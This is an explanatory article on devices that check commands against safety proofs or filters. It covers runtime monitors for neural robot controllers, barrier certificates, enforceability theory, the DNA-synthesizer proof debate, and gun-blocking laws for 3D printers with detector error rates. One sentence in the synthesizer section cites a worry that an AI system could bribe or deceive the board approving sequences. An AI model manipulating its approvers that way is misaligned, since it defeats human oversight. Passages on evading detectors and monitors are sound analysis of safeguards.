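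(d ≥ εV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0

The model assumes the robot stops instantly. The researchers justified this by driving the robot slowly and subtracting its stopping distance, about 2.5 centimetres, from the measured distance.

A proof of this formula doesn't automatically cover the software that implements it. The proof uses real numbers, but a computer stores rounded ones, so VeriPhy calculates with a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. If the ranges of two compared quantities overlap, the program can't determine whether the command is safe, so it uses the fallback. A verified compiler then translates the program into machine code, completing a chain of proofs from the equations of motion to the processor's instructions.

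Bohrer and colleagues tested the system on a GoPiGo3, an inexpensive robot with a top speed of 25 centimetres per second. Each cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because of the distance sensor's software. With ε = 0.22 seconds, the robot must stop once it is less than 5.5 centimetres from an obstacle. They started it 75 centimetres from an obstacle and tried two untrusted controllers, one correct and one that accelerated to top speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it. The robot also followed an obstacle that moved away, and stopped before reaching one that moved closer.

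These experiments show that the monitor is permissive enough to be useful and that it catches the faulty controller. They don't test the harder assumption that the obstacle behaves as modeled. If something rushes at the robot, the check on the surroundings raises an alarm and the robot tries to stop, but no theorem covers what happens next.

The trusted base is also larger than readers might expect from the word "verified". It includes the cores of two general theorem provers (about 12,000 lines in total), a hand-written program that reads the proof file, the software that settles arithmetic questions, and the drivers for the sensor and motors. The untrusted controller must also be unable to write to the monitor's memory.

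VeriPhy rechecks the full safety proof with a separate verified checker, which takes 6.5 seconds for the robot, about 30 times the length of a control cycle. The robot therefore could not check such a proof for every command, but if the check runs once before the first start, the delay is negligible.

This arrangement also lets programmers make most updates without a new proof. They can rewrite the untrusted controller because the monitor checks only its commands. Changing the top speed doesn't require a new proof either, because the theorem holds for any V and ε. But a robot that has to drive around obstacles needs a new model and a new proof.

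A device could also require such a proof before accepting new control software, much as operating systems in the 1990s could with proof-carrying code. VeriPhy does not do this by itself, and its output acts at run time as a filter with a proven formula.

### Proving a neural controller safe

With a monitor, nobody has to trust the neural network, but the monitor may keep overriding it. The alternative is to prove that the network itself never gives an unsafe command. The usual tool is a barrier certificate, a function B of the state that engineers choose so that three things hold for limits γ ≤ δ < η:

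- B is at most γ in every state where the machine may start.
- B is at least η in every unsafe state.
- If B is at most δ now, it is still at most δ after the next step.

The machine then can't reach an unsafe state, since B would have to rise from δ to η. For the cart, B could be the stopping distance minus the distance to the wall, with γ and δ at −0.1 metres and η at 0.

Control barrier functions use the same idea, but a filter evaluates the function only in the cart's current state. A certificate for a neural controller needs the third condition to hold in every state the cart could be in, with the commands the network would give there. A Lyapunov function needs a similar proof for every state in some region, and the machine then never leaves it.

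The number of possible states grows as quickly here as in a shield's table. Verification software divides up the space more efficiently than a table does, but the number of state variables still limits which systems it can verify. According to *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities* (2026), exact verification of neural Lyapunov functions reaches systems with six to twelve state variables. A drone needs twelve: three each for its position, velocity, orientation and rotation. A humanoid with 33 joints needs at least 66, an angle and a speed for each joint.

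Many results also come with conditions. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) proves, for every state in a region, that a neural controller for a ten-state drone pulls neighbouring flight paths together. Some simulated flights left that region before returning, and the proof didn't cover them while they were outside. One test in *Closing the Loop* (2026) covers five seconds of flight by a twelve-state drone, in 50 steps of a tenth of a second. One benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) replaces a drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them. That makes the proof easier, but it then applies to the network rather than the original equations. For systems with random disturbances, the method in *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) still reaches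 only five dimensions.

The main exception is *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, in which Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) certified a network of oscillators with 13,659 states and a traffic network with 1,000. Their method needs a monotone system, in which a larger starting value never leads to a smaller result later. For example, more cars on the road now must never mean fewer cars later. The method also requires that any state larger than an unsafe state is unsafe too. Checking the extreme cases at the edge of the safe region is then enough, and the number of simulations needed grows only in proportion to the number of states.

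The cart driving straight at a wall meets these conditions, because being further forward or moving faster is never safer. A cart steering around a forklift does not, because a position beyond the forklift can be safe while a position level with it is not. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but their theorem still requires the unsafe states to have the right shape.

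#### A controller for antibiotic doses

A proof can cover unlimited time when the system is simple enough. *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) trained a neural network to choose doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration gets too high. Every 12 hours, the network chooses a dose based on the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. This is a case study on a simplified model of the body, and no hospital uses the network.

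They used Rocq, a program for writing and checking proofs, to prove that the concentration never exceeds the limit, however many doses are given, if each new dose adds no more at its peak than the room left below the limit. The proof assumes that each dose peaks before the next is given. They then used Marabou, a solver for neural networks, to check that the network always chooses such a dose. They added Marabou's result to the Rocq proof as an axiom, so the full proof depends on Marabou being correct.

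The proven rule has the same form as the inflow rule for the water tank. If each milligram raises the concentration by k at its peak, the dose must be at most (limit − current concentration)/k. An infusion pump could apply this rule itself with one subtraction and one division, and it has 12 hours to do so. The proof about the network also shows that the pump would never have to overrule it, which matters if a corrected dose could be a bad treatment. But the pump's own check would protect equally well against an overdose, and it would keep working after somebody retrained the network.

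### Which scope suits which machine

| | One command | Planned path | Whole controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| When someone makes the proof | Every control cycle | With every new path | Once, before use |
| Time available for checking | Less than one cycle | Tens of milliseconds for a car, minutes or more for a fixed job | Hours if necessary |
| Freedom of the controller | Any command with a provable way out | Any path with a provable safe ending | Behind a monitor, whatever the model permits. A network with its own proof must stay unchanged |
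| Cost of new control software | None | None | None behind a monitor, a new proof for a retrained network |

All three need a new model if the machine itself changes, for example if it gets weaker brakes.

The loop that regulates the current in a motor runs too fast for the device to check any but the smallest certificates. It is also a short program that has few states and rarely changes, so a single proof before delivery suits it well.

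For a vehicle, it is better to prove that each planned path is safe. Its surroundings change too much for one proof to cover every street, and a single command gives too little information about where the vehicle is going. Pek and Althoff's figures suggest that a car can check a new path more than 20 times a second.

A one-off machining job is also a path, but all of it is known beforehand and there are no other road users to predict. Suppose an AI system writes a program to cut a single metal part in 20 minutes, and the machine receives a new position every millisecond. Checking each command would take 1.2 million proofs. One proof for the whole job could show that the tool never hits a clamp and never exceeds the permitted speed, and a five-minute check before cutting starts would be acceptable. The weak point is that the proof assumes the clamps are where the operator said they were, so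 the machine could touch each one with a probe before it starts.

Many machines will need more than one kind of proof, because a proof about a path assumes that the machine follows it. Suppose engineers prove once that the motor controller keeps the cart within 3 centimetres of any path, as long as the load is under 500 kilograms. Every proof about a path can then treat each obstacle as 3 centimetres larger on all sides, and the drive only has to confirm that each command belongs to the path it accepted.

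If somebody then puts a 600-kilogram pallet on the cart, the theorem about the motor controller no longer applies, but every new path still has a valid proof. The proof for each path must therefore also show that the conditions of the motor controller theorem hold. Here the condition concerns the weight of the load, so the cart needs a way to weigh it. A check like the one ModelPlex makes on the surroundings would add some protection. If the cart strays more than 3 centimetres from its path, something in the model is wrong, and the drive can brake while there may still be room to stop.

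## Which safety rules can a device check for itself?

A device can check a safety rule only if it has the information the rule depends on. The cart with the heavy pallet needed a scale as well as a proof checker, because the theorem about its motor controller holds only for loads under 500 kilograms. Some rules require only the command, others require measurements of the device or its surroundings, and a few depend on facts that no sensor can supply.

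| Information needed | Example device | Formal rule |
|---|---|---|
| The command | Factory screwdriver | The commanded torque is at most 5 newton-metres |
| The device's own state | Robot arm | At every moment t until the arm can stop, the hand's position p(t) lies inside the workspace W |
| The surroundings | Delivery robot | At every moment t until the robot can stop, and for every person i, the area R(t) that the robot covers doesn't overlap the area Hᵢ(t) that the person could reach |
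| Purpose or distant effects | DNA synthesizer | The sequence s is not harmful |

The synthesizer's rule looks formal but isn't, because nobody has a definition of "harmful" that a program could apply.

### Torque, dose, force and people

The screwdriver only has to compare two numbers, but its rule covers only the command, not what the motor does. A cart that refuses any command above 2 metres per second can still roll down a ramp at 3, so limiting its actual speed requires a speed sensor.

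A limit on a single dose works like the torque limit, but a daily limit also needs a memory and a clock. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses the same kind of rule for software agents that make payments. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and each day, and allows a payment v only if total + v ≤ c, where c is the cap. An infusion pump could apply this rule to a drug, but with a cap of 4 grams per calendar day, it could give 4 grams at 23:50 and another 4 at 00:10. A cap on any 24-hour period prevents this, but requires the pump to store the time of every recent dose. Neither version accounts for doses from a second pump connected to the same patient.

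A robot arm can calculate where its hand is from its joint angles and the lengths of its parts. It can measure contact force once it touches something, but to check a command beforehand it has to predict that force, which is harder. If an arm with effective mass m hits a surface of stiffness k at speed v, the peak force is about v√(mk). At 0.25 m/s, an effective mass of 4 kilograms produces about 50 newtons against padding with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre, and 500 newtons against a surface a hundred times stiffer. So the arm can check a force limit by itself only if the engineers assume the stiffest surface it could ever hit.

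The delivery robot can't fully check a rule about "every person", because it can only check the rule for people its software has detected. A stricter rule keeps the robot out of any space that its scanner hasn't shown to be empty, which is roughly what the monitor in MIT's model car did, but the robot will then also stop for cardboard boxes.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Replacing a rule with a stricter one is a standard move in the theory of enforcement. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered a monitor that watches one run of a program, step by step, and stops the program when the next step would break a rule. He proved that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if it meets three conditions:

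- Whether a run breaks the rule depends on that run alone, not on what else the program might have done.
- Nothing that happens later can repair a violation.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a rule a safety property if every run that breaks it reaches a step after which the rule stays broken, whatever happens next. "The cart never touches the wall" is a safety property, because the log of any run that breaks it contains the moment of contact, and backing away afterwards doesn't undo that contact.

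Schneider also notes that a monitor for a stricter rule enforces the looser one. However, such a monitor stops some harmless runs, and in the extreme case it stops all of them.

#### Promises

A vending machine should deliver a drink after taking the money. A monitor can't enforce this, because however long the customer has waited, the drink might still come. Schneider shows, in a similar example of a paid service, that a monitor can prevent the provider from doing anything other than serving the customer after payment, but can't prevent the provider from stopping. A vending machine that takes the money and then does nothing would satisfy the enforceable version of the rule.

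#### Secrets

Suppose a hospital doesn't want anyone to learn from a delivery cart's route which drug it is carrying, and the cart takes the east lift. If it takes that lift with every drug, the route reveals nothing, but if it goes that way only with opioids, anyone who sees it there knows what is inside. A monitor that sees only this run can't tell whether the route leaks information, because that depends on what the cart would have done with other drugs. The monitor could instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "always take the east lift".

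#### Deadlines

"The cooling valve opens within 3 seconds of an overheating alarm" is a safety property, because any violation is evident as soon as the 3 seconds are up. But a monitor that can only refuse steps can't enforce it, because it can't stop the clock. Schneider noticed this gap, and *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) resolved it by separating the events a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as clock ticks. A monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation is caused by an event it can prevent. The cooling rule fails this test because a clock tick is what violates it. "The motor doesn't restart for 3 seconds after a fault" passes, because only a restart command can violate it, and the monitor can refuse that command.

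Motion causes the same problem as time. When a monitor stops a program, the program does nothing more, and Ray's theory likewise assumes that a blocked action has no outside effect. But a moving cart keeps rolling when its drive refuses a command, so the device cannot enforce "never touch the wall" by refusing commands at the last moment. It can enforce the stricter rule that every command must leave the cart in a recoverable state, because only a command can break that rule.

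So the fallback also partly determines which rules a device can enforce. If the device can open the cooling valve without waiting for the controller, it can enforce the deadline.

### How much further proofs reach

Schneider's theorem excludes compilers and theorem provers, because they can reason about everything a program might do instead of watching a single run. He left open how much this reasoning adds. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compared monitors with checks that accept or reject a program before it runs. It showed that a monitor with access to the program's text can enforce everything that such a check can, because it can run the same check as soon as the program loads. The additional enforcement power comes from information about the program, and in principle the timing of the check doesn't matter.

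For the hospital cart, this means that the device needs the routing program and not just its commands. The obligation compares two runs:

for all drugs d₁ and d₂, and all journeys j: Route(d₁, j) = Route(d₂, j)

If the device accepts only a routing program with a proof of this statement, the route reveals nothing about the drug. Hamlen and colleagues also describe a simpler solution to a similar problem, in which an untrusted program must not learn that a secret file exists. No monitor can enforce this rule, but a tool can enforce it by rewriting the program so that the file is removed from every directory listing the program requests. The hospital could likewise withhold the drug's name from the routing software, and then no proof about routes would be needed.

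Proofs also help with questions that no program can answer in every case, such as whether a given program eventually finishes. Without a proof, a checker needs a stricter rule that it can test itself, and Hamlen and colleagues suggest accepting only programs that finish within 100 steps. A proof gate could accept a program that runs for a billion steps if the sender proves that it finishes.

Checking a proof with each command can't guarantee that a valve opens by a deadline, because an untrusted controller can send nothing when the alarm sounds. A proof that the whole controller always opens the valve in time is enough, as long as the device keeps running that controller and the valve works. When proofs come with each command, the device can apply the requirement to an earlier command instead. The reactor accepts a command to start heating only with a proof that a cooling plan, already stored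 in the device, keeps the temperature below the limit whatever the controller does next. This is the same argument as for the cart's braking, with cooling as the fallback.

Guarantees about the outside world remain conditional. A proof that the cart delivers every pallet might show that the remaining distance shrinks by at least 10 centimetres in each cycle, but it would hold only if nobody locked a door on the way.

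### The DNA synthesizer dispute

The rules discussed so far concern things engineers can at least define, such as a position, a temperature or a route, but the sharpest dispute about proof-gated devices is over a rule engineers can't yet define.

A DNA synthesizer builds DNA molecules from a sequence the user supplies, and some sequences could help someone cause an epidemic. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023 that such machines should not operate without a proof of safety, but their paper left unclear what the proof would show. It describes AI design tools that produce only what is provably safe for humans, and elsewhere synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A machine could meet the second requirement with a list of pathogens, but to meet the first it would need a theory of how any possible sequence affects people. The critics mostly attacked the first requirement.

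Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that biology lacks the complete set of rules a formal proof needs. He argued that the only precise way to predict whether a new virus would harm people is to simulate it inside a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, which had about 2 billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Simulating a body would also require detailed data about its starting state, which nobody can collect.

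A safety proof doesn't always need the simulation Dickson demands. Omohundro's counterexample is a weight on a spring. Its energy E = ½mv² + ½kx² stays constant, so the weight can never move further than √(2E/k) from its resting point, and proving this requires no simulation. The cart's braking proof is also short because it needs only a minimum braking strength, not a description of every brake pad. But both proofs start from a simple law that connects the quantity people care about to something they can measure, and nobody has found such a law for harm to human health.

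Omohundro also answered that physicists do have complete laws for everyday conditions, since biology obeys physics. Others in the discussion doubted that this helps, because even the freezing of water is very hard to calculate from those laws. They seem right about devices, since a proof checker has nothing to check if nobody can calculate with the law.

#### Faults in somebody else's system

Another critic made an argument that also applies to software. A program for a robot can come with a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions, because this depends only on the program. A proof that the program never does damage anywhere on the internet would have to cover every server it might reach, including faults that nobody has found. A series of ordinary requests, each harmless on its own, might trigger such a fault in an old database server, and the proof checker doesn't have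 the code of all those servers.

A rule about the device's own behaviour covers its possible commands and states, which its makers can describe, while a rule against harm in general covers everything the device might affect. If the device affects servers, somebody could in principle obtain the exact code they run, but a synthesized molecule may end up in bodies, which have no such code.

The same gap exists on a smaller scale in ordinary machines. A proof that the warehouse cart never touches a wall doesn't cover a pallet sliding off onto someone's foot. Engineers can add a rule about tilting loads after the first accident, or earlier if they foresee the problem. The cart can probably do harm in few enough ways for this to work reasonably well.

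#### A thousand years of microbiology

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, criticised the synthesizer proposal as part of a broader case against overclaiming. He estimated that it asks for "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and noted that the function of about 40 percent of human RNA is unknown. More broadly, he argued that after proving something about a world model, somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather people spent the effort working out which threats matter and why, though he still wants formal methods as one part of a portfolio.

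The thousand years are a figure of speech, and AI may greatly shorten the time needed. But better AI for biology would first give better predictions. A prediction that a sequence is 99.9 percent likely to be harmless is useful, but it isn't a proof, and a device that relied on it would be a filter that uses a trained model to judge sequences.

Ray's analysis covers gates of this kind. For any given rate of missed violations, the information available to the judge limits how low the rate of false alarms can go, and no software wrapped around the judge can do better without new information. Engineers can measure the judge's errors on known violations, but those figures hold only if future violations resemble the known ones, which they wouldn't if somebody deliberately searched for a sequence that the judge gets wrong.

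Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues from information theory that any specification of an outside, ambiguous concept like "harm" must be incomplete. Young proposes enforcing limits physically instead, whatever state the software is in. But incompleteness matters less for some rules than for others. A machine that refuses only the sequences on a forbidden list will make anything missing from that list, while a machine that makes only the sequences on an approved list will refuse anything missing from it.

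#### Omohundro's reply

Omohundro says that he and Tegmark never meant the synthesizer to judge sequences at all. In his account, a biosafety board decides which sequences are safe. The machine checks only that a sequence is on the board's list or carries the board's cryptographic signature. With L for the list, the rule becomes

s ∈ L or the board's signature on s is valid

Checking each sequence against an approved list turns a rule about distant effects into a rule about the command, as simple in principle as the screwdriver's torque limit. The machine doesn't need to assess biological effects, and an AI system's arguments can't change the result of the check. The machine doesn't need to store the list either. A standard method called a Merkle tree condenses a list of any length into one 32-byte number, and whoever orders an approved sequence can prove that it is on the list by sending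 a short chain of such numbers. For a list of a billion sequences, the chain has about 30 links and takes up less than a kilobyte. The chain certifies that a sequence is on the list but doesn't prove anything about its biological effects.

An exact list also resists opponents better than general design rules do. Omohundro had suggested elsewhere in the discussion that engineers could write the rules for safe bridges in Lean, so that a bridge designed by AI would come with a proof that it follows them. One reply was that those rules work because the people following them want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and still make it fall. With an exact list, an opponent can choose only sequences that the board has already examined.

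Under this reply, the device has proof only that the board approved the sequence, not that the sequence is safe. The board therefore becomes part of the trusted base, even though it can make mistakes or give in to pressure. Omohundro's own worry that an AI system could bribe or deceive human approvers applies to the board too. Approval also covers only the sequence, not what a buyer later does with the molecule.

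The larger drawback is that research often needs a sequence nobody has made before, and there are 4¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰², possible sequences of a thousand letters. A board that reviewed each new one would slow down a lot of harmless work, especially when AI systems design candidates by the thousand. The board could instead approve whole families, such as every version of an enzyme that differs from a known one only at five named positions. With 20 possible building blocks at each position, one decision would cover 20⁵, or 3.2 million, versions. The machine could easily check that a sequence belongs to the family, but the board would be vouching for millions of molecules that nobody has tested.

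The critics were right about the broad version of the proposal, but their objections don't apply to Omohundro's version, which doesn't attempt what they said was impossible. His synthesizer is no longer strictly a proof-gated device, since the remaining formal proofs are about the machine itself, mainly that nobody can make it skip the check. The approach works only where people can list in advance what is acceptable, which is much harder for a general-purpose machine such as a 3D printer that is supposed to refuse gun parts.

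## What do printers that refuse jobs show?

No 3D printer has to refuse gun parts yet, although New York and California both passed laws in 2026 that may require it. Colour copiers, however, began refusing to copy banknotes in the 1990s, and until January 2025 many drones in the United States wouldn't take off near an airport. These machines check for something forbidden and allow everything else, whereas a proof gate allows only commands that have been proven safe.

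Millions of people have owned a machine that refuses some of their commands, and their experience is the best available evidence of how the public would react to a proof gate.

### Banknotes

In 2002 Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, had a new colour copier that wouldn't copy banknotes. He worked out that it was responding to a pattern of five small rings, which he named the EURion constellation because it looks a bit like Orion. Euro notes have the rings scattered over the background. Designers of other notes hid the rings in the picture, for example as the heads of musical notes on a British £20 note featuring the composer Edward Elgar.

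Copier makers don't publish their detection methods, but the pattern makes detection easy. Five rings have ten distances between them, and turning the note on the glass changes none of them. A detector only has to find rings of the right size and compare their distances with stored values. Many ordinary pictures contain five small rings, but hardly any have them in those positions.

The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which now has about 30 members, developed the Counterfeit Deterrence System, a module that companies can build into their software, scanners and printers. Steven Murdoch, also at Cambridge, showed in 2004 that the software version doesn't depend on the five rings. The central banks have not published what it detects instead.

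No law forced companies to use the module. Adobe put it in the 2003 version of Photoshop, its image editor, without telling customers, who found out when the program refused to open pictures of money. In January 2004 Adobe acknowledged that it had added the code at the central banks' request and didn't know how the code worked. The central banks announced the system publicly two months later. They say the system can't track what people do with their computers.

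Nobody outside the central banks seems to have measured how much counterfeiting the system prevents. Bloomberg reported in 2014 that inkjet and laser printers had produced nearly 60 percent of the counterfeit money recovered in the United States the previous year, compared with less than 1 percent in 1995. The system didn't end home counterfeiting, but printers also became far better and cheaper in those years, and the share might have been higher without it. The European Central Bank counted only 18 counterfeits per million genuine euro notes in 2024, but the notes also have holograms and raised print, and we can't tell from that figure how much each feature helped.

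Banknotes are about the easiest thing for a printer to recognise and refuse. There are only a few hundred designs, and their designers want machines to recognise them. They can put the same mark on a new note, so a copier built in 2005 can recognise a note designed in 2020. Almost nobody has a good reason to print a full-size, two-sided copy of a banknote, so refusing does little harm. Gun designs have none of these advantages. Anyone can draw a new one, and its designer has no reason to mark it.

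### The laws in New York and California

New York's law came first, and the governor signed it on 27 May 2026 as part of the state budget, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), state officials must convene a working group of experts within 90 days of the section taking effect. The group then has a year to recommend standards for "blocking technology", and the state has another nine months to turn them into rules. Starting one year after the rules appear, a second section, in the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), bans the sale or delivery of any printer without this technology.

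The sales ban in California's AB 2047 depends on ASTM International, a private body that writes technical standards. Under the final text, available in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must check every three months, starting by July 2027, whether ASTM has published a standard for blocking technology. If it has, and the standard shows that the technology is feasible, the department has 24 months to issue its own guidance or regulations, and the ban starts a year after that.

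| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Signed | 27 May 2026 | 26 September 2026 |
| What a printer must refuse | Firearms, unfinished frames and receivers, other major components, and parts that convert a gun to automatic fire | Firearms and parts that convert a gun to automatic fire |
| Machines covered | 3D printers and computer-controlled machines that cut material away | 3D printers |
| Start of the sales ban | About 2029 if the state uses all the time it has | Mid-2032 at the latest, if it starts at all |
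| What can stop it | The working group reports that blocking isn't feasible | ASTM publishes no standard by 1 July 2029 |
| Exemptions | Buyers with both a gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence, after the attorney general approves | Printers used only to make props for the entertainment industry, plus any exceptions the department adds |
| Penalty | $5,000 per machine for sellers in the gun industry | None in the act itself |

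As of December 2026, neither ban is in force. New York's working group isn't due to make its recommendations until 2027, and California is waiting for ASTM.

An earlier version of the California bill was much stricter. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) analysed a June version that included a ban from December 2029, penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, and a new crime of disabling the blocking technology to make guns. The final text has none of these. *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened*, from the 3D-printing news site Fabbaloo, explains that the legislature dropped its order for the department to create its own standard and decided to wait for ASTM's. But the amendments also removed an exemption for printers sold only to aerospace, car, medical and engineering companies.

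The remaining exemptions are odd. California exempts film studios' prop departments but not licensed gun manufacturers, which may legally print guns. New York does the opposite, so a prop maker there who wants to print a replica pistol would need a gunsmith's licence to buy an unrestricted printer.

#### A gate in the wording only

Both states define blocking technology in nearly the same words. The printer must not start any job until an algorithm has evaluated the file and the file is "determined not to be" one that would produce a gun. Taken literally, this is close to a proof gate, because the printer refuses every job by default and starts only after the algorithm has cleared the file.

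The methods under discussion do the opposite. ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes software that compares each design with a library of known gun parts and rejects any that are similar. If a design resembles nothing in the library, the software will "determine" that it isn't a gun, although it has only failed to find a match. The June version of the California bill more or less allowed for this, since it barred the department from requiring an algorithm to catch every forbidden file.

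### What a shape can show

A printer receives a shape, or a list of movements that produce one, but the laws are about what the shape is for. A part for a gun can look much like a part for a door hinge or a tool housing, as a member of the Open Source Hardware Association told the trade publication 3D Printing Industry. Rules about purpose generally have this difficulty. If a licensed gunsmith and a teenager send the same file to the same model of printer, one job may be legal and the other a crime, and no analysis of the file can distinguish them.

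Thingiverse, a site for sharing free printing files, bans working guns and their critical parts but allows costume props, airsoft models and toy replicas, according to Tom's Hardware's *3D printing companies turn to AI to block production of ghost guns*. A website can tell these apart using titles, descriptions and human moderators, but a printer usually has only the geometry.

Even the legal definition of a firearm is in dispute. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge struck down parts of a rule on when an unfinished part counts as a firearm. The ruling protects the company that sued and the members of a gun-rights group. State laws have their own definitions, but a programmer writing a geometric test for an "unfinished frame" will still have to decide which shapes count.

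#### Measured error rates

Recognising known designs is a much easier task, and researchers have measured how well detectors do it. Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing* tested detectors on 28 designs, all for the same small part, which makes a Glock pistol fire automatically. The researchers made thousands of disguised copies and mixed them with models of everyday objects and machine parts.

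The best detector, which uses no AI, calculates the frequencies at which a surface with the shape in a file would vibrate and compares them with those of known devices. In tests, it missed 2 of about 4,000 disguised devices, raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless models, and took about a tenth of a second per file. Two neural networks did almost as well. Comparing exact digital fingerprints of files, which the researchers call the industry's current practice, did no better than chance.

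The Columbia researchers conclude that "the technology is there", which seems right for known designs of this one device. But they acknowledge that the detectors will miss designs that aren't in the catalogue, and they expect this to be the most likely way around a real system. Their software also had the complete 3D model, while a printer often receives only movement instructions. The harmless models were everyday objects and ordinary machine parts, so the test shows little about toy guns, holsters or pistol grips for power tools, which are the most likely to cause false alarms.

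Finding no false alarms in 1,000 files is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true rate were 0.3 percent, a test of 1,000 files would still find none about one time in twenty, because 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. If printers with such a detector received a million jobs a day, a 0.3 percent rate would mean 3,000 wrongful refusals. The rate the researchers consider acceptable, 1 in 10,000, would mean 100. If 50 of the million jobs were for these devices and the detector caught them all, two out of three refusals would still be wrong at that lower rate.

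Covering more kinds of part makes this harder. With 50 kinds, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a false match, up to 5,000 harmless jobs a day could be refused. The researchers think that their methods would extend to other parts with more data, and that even modest university computers could reach the target rates. They may be right, but nobody has yet published a test of this.

### The arguments over the laws

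Supporters point to the growing number of 3D-printed guns. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the California bill, cites a report by Everytown for Gun Safety, the bill's sponsor, that recoveries of these guns rose by 1,000 percent between 2020 and 2024. The Columbia researchers report that New York City police seized about 100 in 2019 and over 600 in 2022. The Associated Press reports that privately made guns recovered in crimes nationwide rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023, but the federal count doesn't separate printed guns from those assembled from kits.

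Some of the supporters' examples fit the policy better than others. Bauer-Kahan mentions a raid in Santa Rosa in which police found three printers and 167 firearms, 150 of them with obliterated serial numbers. Those 150 guns must once have had serial numbers, so most were probably made in factories, and blocking technology wouldn't have affected them. *Leading the Way*, from the gun-safety group Moms Demand Action, gives a better example, in which police found 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns and two printers in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose.

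That case also suggests that the two sides disagree about who the laws are supposed to stop. The digital rights group EFF objected in June that the California bill no longer required protection against a technically skilled user, only protection that would "substantially reduce the likelihood" of foreseeable attempts. EFF took this to mean that the legislature had given up on the bill working. A supporter could reply that a door lock doesn't stop a skilled burglar either. Neither side has good data on how determined most people who print guns are. If most just download a popular file and press a button, a catalogue of popular files could prevent a good deal of gun printing, but if most are determined, it will mostly inconvenience other users.

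The 3D-printing industry is divided. Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing told the Associated Press that his group supports the laws but that "it's not going to work", and that stricter detection would also block more of the wrong things. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which sells shape-search software, said that the technology is mature and ready for this use. Physna would presumably gain sales if the laws take effect, but the Columbia results support his claim for known designs. In July, a national group of prosecutors asked three large manufacturers, Bambu Lab, Creality and Flashforge, to adopt blocking technology, according to Fabbaloo's *US Prosecutors Call on Bambu Lab, Creality, and Flashforge* (2026).

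EFF's main worry is surveillance. If software has to inspect every print, a manufacturer could obtain copies of customers' unreleased designs, which might then leak or reach the government. EFF also expects manufacturers to use the requirement to lock customers into their own software and to charge businesses more for unrestricted machines. The privacy risk depends on where the check runs. Columbia's detectors ran on a laptop in a fraction of a second, so a printer or the computer next to it could do the check without sending the file anywhere. Neither statute requires this, though, and checking files on a company's server is the obvious way to keep a catalogue up to date.

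Gun-rights groups object to the aim as well as the method. NRA-ILA's *California* (2026), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, calls the bill an attack on lawful technology and says, citing people in the industry, that blocking technology doesn't exist and can't be built. That is too strong if it refers to technology that recognises known parts, but fair if it refers to technology that recognises any gun part. The objection to the aim doesn't depend on error rates. Many Americans may legally make a gun for their own use, depending on the state, and a more accurate detector won't reassure people who think they should be able to.

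### Drones that stopped at a line

DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, built no-fly zones into its products for over a decade. A drone compared its satellite position with a stored map and wouldn't take off inside a closed zone or fly into one. After a DJI drone crashed on the White House lawn in January 2015, the company released an update that closed a circle of about 25 kilometres around central Washington.

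The rule is far simpler than the one for guns because checking whether a drone is outside the closed zones requires only a map and the drone's position, not its purpose. Yet pilots often had good reasons to be inside a closed zone, such as inspecting a runway or searching for a missing person. DJI let users with verified accounts unlock some zones themselves and asked for documents before it opened others. A pilot with permission from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls American airspace, could therefore still have to wait for permission from a private company.

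On 13 January 2025, DJI announced that its drones in the United States would no longer enforce the zones. It replaced its own map with the FAA's, and the app now shows a warning that the pilot can dismiss. DJI had made a similar change in Europe a year earlier. It argued that the pilot is responsible for a flight, that the FAA doesn't require manufacturers to build in such limits, and that delays had particularly affected emergency services. It also pointed out that drones must now broadcast an identification signal, so the authorities can find a pilot who breaks the rules.

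Four days before the change, a small DJI drone hit a firefighting plane over the Palisades fire in Los Angeles, in airspace the FAA had closed, and made a hole in its wing. Brendan Schulman, who used to run DJI's policy work, warned that the change could greatly affect pilots who know little about airspace rules. But the collision happened while the zones were still in force. The pilot's lawyers said that he had relied on the drone's built-in limits and that they had failed. If so, the safeguard may have made him less careful in a place its map didn't cover.

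### What a proof gate would inherit

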